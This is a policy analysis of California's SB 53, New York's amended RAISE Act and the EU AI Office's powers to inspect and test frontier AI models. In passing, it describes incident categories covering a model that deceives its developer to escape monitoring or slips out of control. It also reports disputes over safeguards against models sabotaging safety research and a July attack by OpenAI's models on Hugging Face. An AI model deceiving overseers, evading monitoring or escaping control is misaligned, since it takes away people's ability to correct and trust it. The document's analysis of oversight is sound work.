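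**The framework.** The document that a large developer must publish and follow has to describe how the company:

- uses national, international and industry standards;
- sets and tests for thresholds of dangerous capability;
- applies safeguards when a model may cross them;
- reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
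- updates the framework;
- protects unreleased weights;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
- manages the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The July text called for a description "in specific detail", but the enacted law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject, so a fairly general document may be enough. The company must review its framework at least once a year. It is bound by the framework but can change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

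Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. The basic report gives the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this is ordinary product information. Only large developers must add safety information, which consists of summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. A company can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

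**Incident reports.** Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
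- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out some serious events. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $400 million of damage to computer systems without injuring anyone, the damage would fall below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes. The July text would have required developers to report any loss of control that damaged property, whatever the amount. It would also have required them to report when a model first crossed one of the company's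 own danger thresholds, which would have warned the state before any harm occurred.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are the only regular information the state receives about unreleased models. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state.

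SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with their officers and directors each quarter.

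Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. The July text also protected companies that help a developer assess its risks, and their staff. Legislators removed that protection, and the committee pointed out in September that this left out auditors and red-teamers, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Auditors and red-teamers are the outsiders most likely to see evidence that a company's published account is wrong.

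A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. The July version would have given companies 30 days to fix the most minor violations before facing a penalty, and the trade associations asked for at least 60 days. The enacted law has no grace period, so it is stricter than the July version in this respect.

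### Outside evaluators under the act

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency reports must state how far outside evaluators took part. The act doesn't set a minimum for either. A company could apparently write that it relies on its own staff except in unusual cases, and then report for each model that no outside evaluator was involved. Readers might think less of the company, but it would be hard to show that the company had broken the law.

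However, a company that promises outside testing in its framework is legally bound to do it until it withdraws the promise, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. Here too, a vague plan exposes the company to less legal risk than a specific commitment such as "an independent laboratory will test every model for biological risks."

The act also requires companies to disclose much less about any outside testing than the July text did. The July text would have required them to publish the results of contracted assessments, how long and how deeply the testers could examine the model before release, whether the testers were independent, and what restrictions the company had placed on them. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended such disclosures because readers may otherwise treat a brief, restricted test as proof of safety. Under the enacted law, a company could report either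 a two-day test by a paid contractor or a three-month study by an independent institute as third-party involvement.

The experts' other idea, a safe harbor for independent researchers, is not in the act at all.

### What the state can do

The act divides the state's role between the Office of Emergency Services, whose usual work is preparing for disasters, and the Attorney General.

| Power under SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |
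|---|---|---|
| Receive | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Whistleblower reports |
| Report | Yearly anonymized, aggregated account of incidents, from 2027 | Yearly anonymized, aggregated account of whistleblower reports, from 2027 |
| Sue | No | Yes, for civil penalties |
| Inspect records or models | No | No |
| Order a change or stop a release | No | No |

The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes incident reports from developers and the public through an online portal, available on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from anyone else. If a developer sends a short, uninformative description of an incident, the office can ask for more and pass the report on, but the law does not oblige developers to answer follow-up questions.

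Either body may forward individual reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The act exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from public-records requests. The annual reports to the governor and the Legislature do not name companies.

The office can make rules only to reduce duplicate reporting. If a federal law or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, the office may let developers follow those instead.

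SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read a company's unredacted safety protocol on request. SB 53 gives no such right over a company's framework, nor any right to enter its premises or examine its models. But SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so the Attorney General keeps the ordinary powers to investigate companies, which proved important in 2026.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Compliance cannot yet be fully assessed, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and the first annual reports are not due until 2027. Two disputes have already arisen from the published documents, both about OpenAI.

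The first began in February, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

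OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

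Outsiders could notice the problem from the published documents. Settling it would have required someone to examine the indirect tests and the experts' reasoning, which an auditor could have done. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The second, simpler dispute concerned a separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework committed OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offense, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and to place it in one of three risk tiers for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.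 The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control.

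If Forlini's description of the May document is accurate, OpenAI either never assigned the tiers, which would violate its framework, or assigned them and left the results out of its transparency reports, even though those reports must summarize them. The company's best defense is probably that its other evaluations amounted to the same assessments under different names, although that is harder to argue for loss of control.

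The potential penalty is small, and it is also uncertain because the act doesn't explain how to count violations. Counting one violation per release would make the maximum $3 million, while counting one per missing tier (three releases with four categories each) would make it $12 million.

California eventually sued OpenAI, but after a security incident rather than a paperwork dispute. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public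 by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance, a type of legal claim that long predates AI laws.

The Attorney General can subpoena evidence that SB 53 does not require a company to disclose. But subpoenas are a poor substitute for routine inspection, because the Attorney General needs a reason to open an investigation, and in this case the reason was an attack that had already happened.

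The attack also changed the politics of the law. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 it called for the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors.

In the November 2026 Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues judged SB 53 to be a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They saw its main purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and thought much would depend on how California implemented it, including how much detail the state expected in frameworks and how it sorted incident reports. They also wanted the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

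The endorsement comes from people close to the law. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the 2025 one, and Cuéllar, who co-led the earlier group, contributed to the new report before moving to Anthropic. Their criticisms are therefore more informative than their endorsement. They concluded that California needed a stronger system for evaluating models and had to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. Legislators had weakened the bill on both points between July and September 2025.

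## What did New York's amendments remove from the RAISE Act, and what did they add?

New York's original bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 with a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing dangerous models. The audit requirement was gone by the time the legislature passed the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten act, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the ban and greatly reduced the penalties. It also created an office to carry out the law, with power to write rules and charge developers for its costs.

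### Did the signed act require an audit?

The texts show that the 2026 amendment did not delete an audit requirement, though two published accounts imply that it did. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties in the bill that the legislature passed. The law firm Kilpatrick, in *From Transparency to Oversight*, described audits as a duty under the act that Hochul signed.

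The bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required every large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the act's main section. The passed text, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces from the Assembly's companion bill, has no such clause.

The confusion probably arose because New York reprints a bill under a new letter each time legislators amend it. Open States (2025), which tracks state bills, dates the Assembly's A print to May 16 and its B print to June 9. Both houses passed the B print on June 12, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). Kilpatrick named the A print as the one Hochul signed. If the A print still contained the audit, legislators removed it between May 16 and June 9. The bill history doesn't include a reason for the removal.

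The audit would have worked much like the one in SB 1047, with a redacted report for the public and the full report for the Attorney General on request. New York's audit requirement would have started sooner, when the act took effect 90 days after signing. It also set fewer rules for auditors, who would have had to follow "best practices" but not state regulations or specific conflict-of-interest rules.

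The passed bill dropped the audit but still mentioned third parties in its requirements for safety protocols. In the introduced bill, a developer's protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to readily determine whether the developer had followed it. In the passed bill, the protocol only had to "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the act, even though the act no longer gave third parties anything to do. The change made it harder for anyone, including journalists and regulators, to check whether a developer had followed its protocol.

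Legislators also dropped the whistleblower protections, which would have let a court award up to $10,000 to each employee who suffered retaliation. The amendment did not restore them, so the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower section of its own.

### What Hochul signed in December 2025

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill from the summer of 2025, called it "centrally a transparency bill". That is fair, since most of the text was about publishing a safety protocol and reporting incidents. But the passed bill also gave the state some powers that SB 53 lacks.

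Before the amendments, the RAISE Act banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required the developer to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploying" included the company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development, testing and legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model private and using it for ordinary business.

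The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a penalty, which in principle could have stopped a release before anyone was hurt. The Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could also have demanded a company's safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it. Companies would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

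However, the bill required no official to read any of this and provided no money for the work. Both bodies have many other responsibilities. The state would have had strong powers but perhaps nobody with the time or technical knowledge to use them.

### Hochul's objections

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until December 9, six months after passing it. A New York governor's deadline to sign or veto starts at delivery, so the delay left months for negotiation. She signed it ten days after delivery, shortly after President Trump ordered a federal challenge to state AI laws.

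Hochul objected in her approval memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her signature depended on the agreed changes, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Caitlin Andrews of the International Association of Privacy Professionals attributed the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Gounardes presented the outcome as a victory over the industry and referred to millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies in his announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

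Hochul's objection explains some of the changes better than others. "Unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" are vague terms, so a developer could reasonably complain that it would not know in advance whether a release was legal. But a $10 million maximum penalty and a right to read a document on request are specific, so the changes to them look more like concessions, or like part of an effort to match California. Hochul said the law would create a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states.

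Uniformity helps companies that must comply in both states, but it also meant that New York gave up provisions California had never adopted, whatever their merits.

### What the amendment removed

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that contains most of SB 53's definitions and duties.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended, signed March 2026 |
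|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of training compute cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Injunctions under the act | Yes | Yes | No |
| State access to the full safety plan | Attorney General, on request | Attorney General and homeland security division, on request | No |
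| Incident reports go to | Attorney General | Attorney General and homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No |
| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes |

For the largest developers, the maximum penalties fell in two stages. For a first violation, the introduced bill set the maximum at 5% of everything a company had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and for a later one, 15%. A company that had spent $2 billion would have faced maximums of $100 million and $300 million. The passed bill replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and the amendment cut these by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The switch to fixed amounts raised the maximum for companies that had spent less than $200 million, the level at which 5% is $10 million and 15% is $30 million.

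The loss of the deployment ban matters most when a company has been open about a danger. A company's tests might show, for example, that a model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, while the company's framework permits release anyway. Under the passed bill, the Attorney General could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable and asked a judge to block the release. The amended act allows the release as long as the company follows its own framework and publishes an honest summary of the results.

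The amended act leaves intact the New York Attorney General's other legal powers, including a general power to seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law. These powers are of little use against a single model release that no law forbids.

Legislators also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the passed bill, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses SB 53's four categories instead, so companies must report a theft only once it has led to death or injury, which is a serious gap for an office meant to warn the state of emerging dangers.

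In a few respects the amended act is stricter than the one it replaced:

- Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100.
- It adds SB 53's transparency reports and its summaries of the risks from internal use.
- The passed bill banned only false statements that a company made knowingly. The amended act also covers careless ones, since a company must show both that it spoke in good faith and that its statement was reasonable.

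New York's wording on frameworks is also slightly tougher than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. They cover the same ten subjects, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's Attorney General could therefore argue that a vague framework doesn't comply. A developer will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording could also improve what Californians read.

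### The new office

Hochul promised "a new office to receive these reports" in her approval memorandum, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators placed the office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office answers to the superintendent, who heads the department.

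**Registration.** A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three people the state can contact. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more, so most would have nobody to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

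The act gives the office no grounds to reject a complete statement, so this requirement differs from a license. A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year.

DFS charges the large developers fees to cover the office's direct and indirect costs, divided in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether to divide the costs by revenue, by number of models or in some other way. The fees should protect the office from legislators cutting its funding, a risk that SB 1047's Frontier Model Division might have faced, but the state still decides how many people the office hires.

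**Incident reports.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report is due even if the developer is still investigating, but the developer may amend it later. For an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York copied California's 24-hour deadline. The developer may send that report to the police or another authority, so the office might not be the first to learn of the risk.

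The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk also follow California's model, except that the office has to agree before a company can switch to another schedule.

As in California, the office must review every developer's incident reports and may share them with other government bodies, inside or outside New York. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that the state could send them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The public will see much less, because New York, like California, exempts the reports from public-records requests. The office's first anonymized annual report is not due until January 2028.

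The office may adopt regulations to implement the act, a much broader power than California's Office of Emergency Services has. New York's office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, such as having developers provide follow-up information after an incident or send their frameworks directly to the office.

Because the act uses the verb "consider", a developer might argue that the office can think about such requirements but not impose them. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would leave the sentence with almost no purpose. A more serious limit is that every example in the act concerns information. The office could probably require companies to report more about their tests, but its authority to set a maximum level of acceptable risk would be weak, since the legislature had just removed a ban of that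 kind.

**Enforcement.** The amended act gives DFS broad rulemaking authority but narrow enforcement power. Davis Wright Tremaine describes both as broad, but the DFS office can impose penalties, after notice and a hearing, only for failures to register, file accurate information or pay the fees. The Attorney General must sue to recover the larger penalties, which cover the same violations by large developers as SB 53's penalties do.

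The Attorney General will depend on the office for much of the evidence. Under the passed bill, developers would have sent incident reports to both the Attorney General and the homeland security division. Developers now send the reports to the office, which must "consider" forwarding them to the Attorney General but doesn't have to.

### Can the office examine a developer?

The amended act gives the office no power to enter a company's premises, demand its internal records, question its staff under oath or test its models. Each developer must name a contact to receive the office's inquiries, but the act doesn't set a deadline for answering them or a penalty for refusing.

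DFS examines banks and insurers under the laws that govern those industries. Legislators put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law and did not extend the department's examination powers to AI developers. The department might try to use its more general investigative powers, but a developer could contest that in court.

Lawyers have nonetheless read the amendment as a step toward direct supervision. Alston & Bird writes that DFS gains "direct regulatory authority" over large AI developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges the closer match with California's law but calls other provisions "a marked departure" from it. There is a good case for this view, because New York has a permanent office with its own funding, inside a department with long experience of supervising complicated companies. The office can write rules and decide what the disclosure statement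 must contain, which could be a useful way to ask developers for more information. After reading two years of incident reports, it would also be well placed to tell legislators which powers it lacks.

The opposing argument is that the law is in substance the same as California's, with no routine outside check on what developers report. The legislature declared in the amendment that it intended "to create more transparency". Andrews noted that the final text reduced developers' duties and closely tracked California's act.

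The California reading is closer to the law as it stands. There was no audit requirement left by the time of the amendment, so the amendment did not replace private audits with public supervision. New York gained a supervisory office, but the state lost two powers a supervisor would want, the right to read the full safety protocol and the injunctions that could have enforced a ban on dangerous releases. The office could recover part of this by regulation, for example by requiring companies to send it their unredacted frameworks, but restoring the ban would take a new law.

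### Gounardes's bill to bring back outside checks

In May 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendment, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require each large developer to hire a third-party verifier every year.

The verifier would report whether the company had followed its framework and where the framework was too unclear to check. It would also judge whether the company's redactions were legitimate and whether its statements to the public and the government matched the verifier's findings. Gounardes's bill would have the verifier publish a summary within 60 days, whereas SB 1047 left publication to the developer. The office and the Attorney General could inspect the full report.

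At first, a developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other and payment did not depend on the result. The office would have to write regulations for accrediting verifiers by July 2028, covering their expertise and conflicts of interest. From 2029, only accredited verifiers could do the work. The office could bar verifiers' employees from taking jobs with developers for a period afterward. It would also decide how much access developers had to give verifiers.

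The new verifier would have a narrower job than the auditor in the original bill. It would mostly check whether a company follows its own plan, while the auditor would also have had to check compliance with the ban on unreasonable risk. But the arrangements for independence are much more developed, and the state would supervise the verifiers even if it never examined a developer itself.

### Preparations for January 2027

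The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background suits an office that will begin by checking filings, but the office would also need scientists and engineers to judge a developer's tests for biological or cyber risks.

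Hochul said on the same occasion that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. The amended act does not require one.

DIGIT opened its online registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1. The act sets no deadline for the office to write regulations, so developers could make their first filings under the statute alone.

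Also on November 10, Hochul launched a separate New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. It will independently test frontier systems and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its researchers will study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). The center could supply some of the technical knowledge that DIGIT needs. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the center access to unreleased models or internal records, so it may have to test the public versions unless companies agree to provide more access.

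In September, Attorney General Letitia James's office publicized a portal for technology workers who want to report dangerous or illegal AI development, which may partly make up for the whistleblower section that legislators dropped. On November 17 she announced an AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will enforce state AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy.

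## What can the EU AI Office demand of a model provider?

The European Commission can make a developer hand over internal records or open a model for testing, which New York's new office has no clear power to do. The Commission can also fine the developer or tell it to take the model off the European market. The Commission's AI Office has had these powers since August 2, 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest of them, the formal request for information.

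### Why the Commission supervises models alone

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, police most of these systems. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models underneath. *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the companies that provide these models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

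Recital 162, part of the act's explanatory preamble, justifies central enforcement as a way to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". The recital does not elaborate, but the practical argument is probably that a few companies offer the same models in all 27 member states, and few people know how to test them. If each country supervised the models itself, 27 authorities would compete for the same specialists to examine the same models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the EU's data protection law, which national authorities enforce.

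National authorities can still ask the Commission to use its powers. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside, it can also ask the AI Office for that information under Article 75. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, while a recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on the same model answers to a national authority.

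The act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes, so the office is not an independent agency. The Commission therefore both negotiates the EU's trade relations and decides whether to fine an American AI company.

### What providers have to do

A "provider" is roughly what the state laws call a developer. Articles 53 and 54 require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. They also require a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

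Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini, they must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model's cybersecurity. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

Article 55 is more demanding than SB 53 because it requires providers to mitigate risk, while SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own frameworks. Under Article 55, the Commission could conclude that a company had followed its plan fully and still done too little. But the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to argue case by case that a company's mitigation was inadequate.

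The duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Monitoring and alerts

The AI Office can monitor a provider without suspecting it of a violation. A broad clause in *Article 89* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Office take the "necessary actions" to check whether providers comply with the act and with any code of practice they have joined. In practice, the Office reads what companies submit and discusses it with them.

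Article 89 also gives "downstream providers", the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain about suspected violations. These complaints are useful because the companies test the models they buy and notice when one behaves differently from its documentation. A complainant has to identify itself, which may discourage a small company that depends on the model. Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool anonymously.

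The scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission recruited to advise on the act, can also warn the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree, and the alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

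The Commission may respond to an alert by using any of its powers, after informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may also do nothing. The panel cannot demand evidence from a company, but it can ask the Commission to request information. An alert mainly makes a danger harder to ignore, since the Commission would later have to explain why it disregarded a written warning from its own experts.

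### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require it to keep, or for any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the act. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first.

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what is required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending one. A company's lawyers can answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

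The main legal limit is that the information must bear on compliance. In practice, the Office also has to know what to ask for. A company asked about its tests for biological risks has no obvious duty to volunteer a worrying result from a cybersecurity test. But the Commission can fine a company for withholding information it was asked for, misleading the Office or obstructing an evaluation, even if the company has broken no other rule, as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

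### Evaluations of the model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can go beyond documents and test a model if the company's answers were insufficient to assess compliance. It can also test a model in the most capable class to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" mean that an alert is not essential. The Office must consult the AI Board before testing, but it doesn't need its consent. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

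Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send a model questions and receive answers, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. This wording left unclear how deep the access could go. Testing through an API resembles using the public product, and source code alone reveals little about a model whose behavior depends on its weights.

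The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) answered the question broadly. The Commission adopted these procedural rules on July 20, and they took effect on August 10, eight days after its enforcement powers. Under them, the access it requests may include:

- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it;
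- every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

The Commission can also set minimum response speeds, so a company can't hold up a large test by answering slowly. It can make the company turn off logging of what the testers do. This is sensible, because a company that saw the test questions might adjust the model to pass.

For the invented company that reported a 12-point gap on its biological weapons test, the Office could use an Article 91 request to obtain the raw scores and the version of the model that the volunteers used. It could use an Article 92 evaluation to run a harder test on the released model with the safeguards removed.

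A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The company can object that an expert lacks the required independence or competence. Before it requests access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention searching a company's offices or questioning its staff. But the July amendments gave the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the AI systems it supervises, and national authorities' powers include inspections. The Office may therefore have a firmer right to inspect premises when investigating a company's chatbot than when investigating the model that runs it.

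### Corrective measures and withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market, or recalling it.

The word "request" sounds optional, but a company that doesn't comply can be liable for a fine.

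The drafting is uneven. The clause on compliance omits Article 55, which contains the duties for the most dangerous models. If a company has not properly assessed the risk that its model will help with cyberattacks, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55. But to request better safeguards under the clause on risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious concern. The clause on withdrawal, the harshest measure, has no such condition, though the Commission would presumably have to justify a withdrawal as proportionate, and a court would probably expect it to have considered milder measures.

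The Commission is more likely to negotiate than to impose a fine. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behavior. A binding promise could produce better safeguards within months, while a fine could be contested in court for years. However, the Commission might accept a vague promise so that it can close the case.

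The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence indicates a violation. The AI Act does not require approval before a release, so this is the Commission's clearest means of stopping one. The power may be open to challenge, because Article 93 does not cover interim measures and a company could argue that the Commission may not give itself a new power in rules meant to settle procedure.

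### Fines and how they compare

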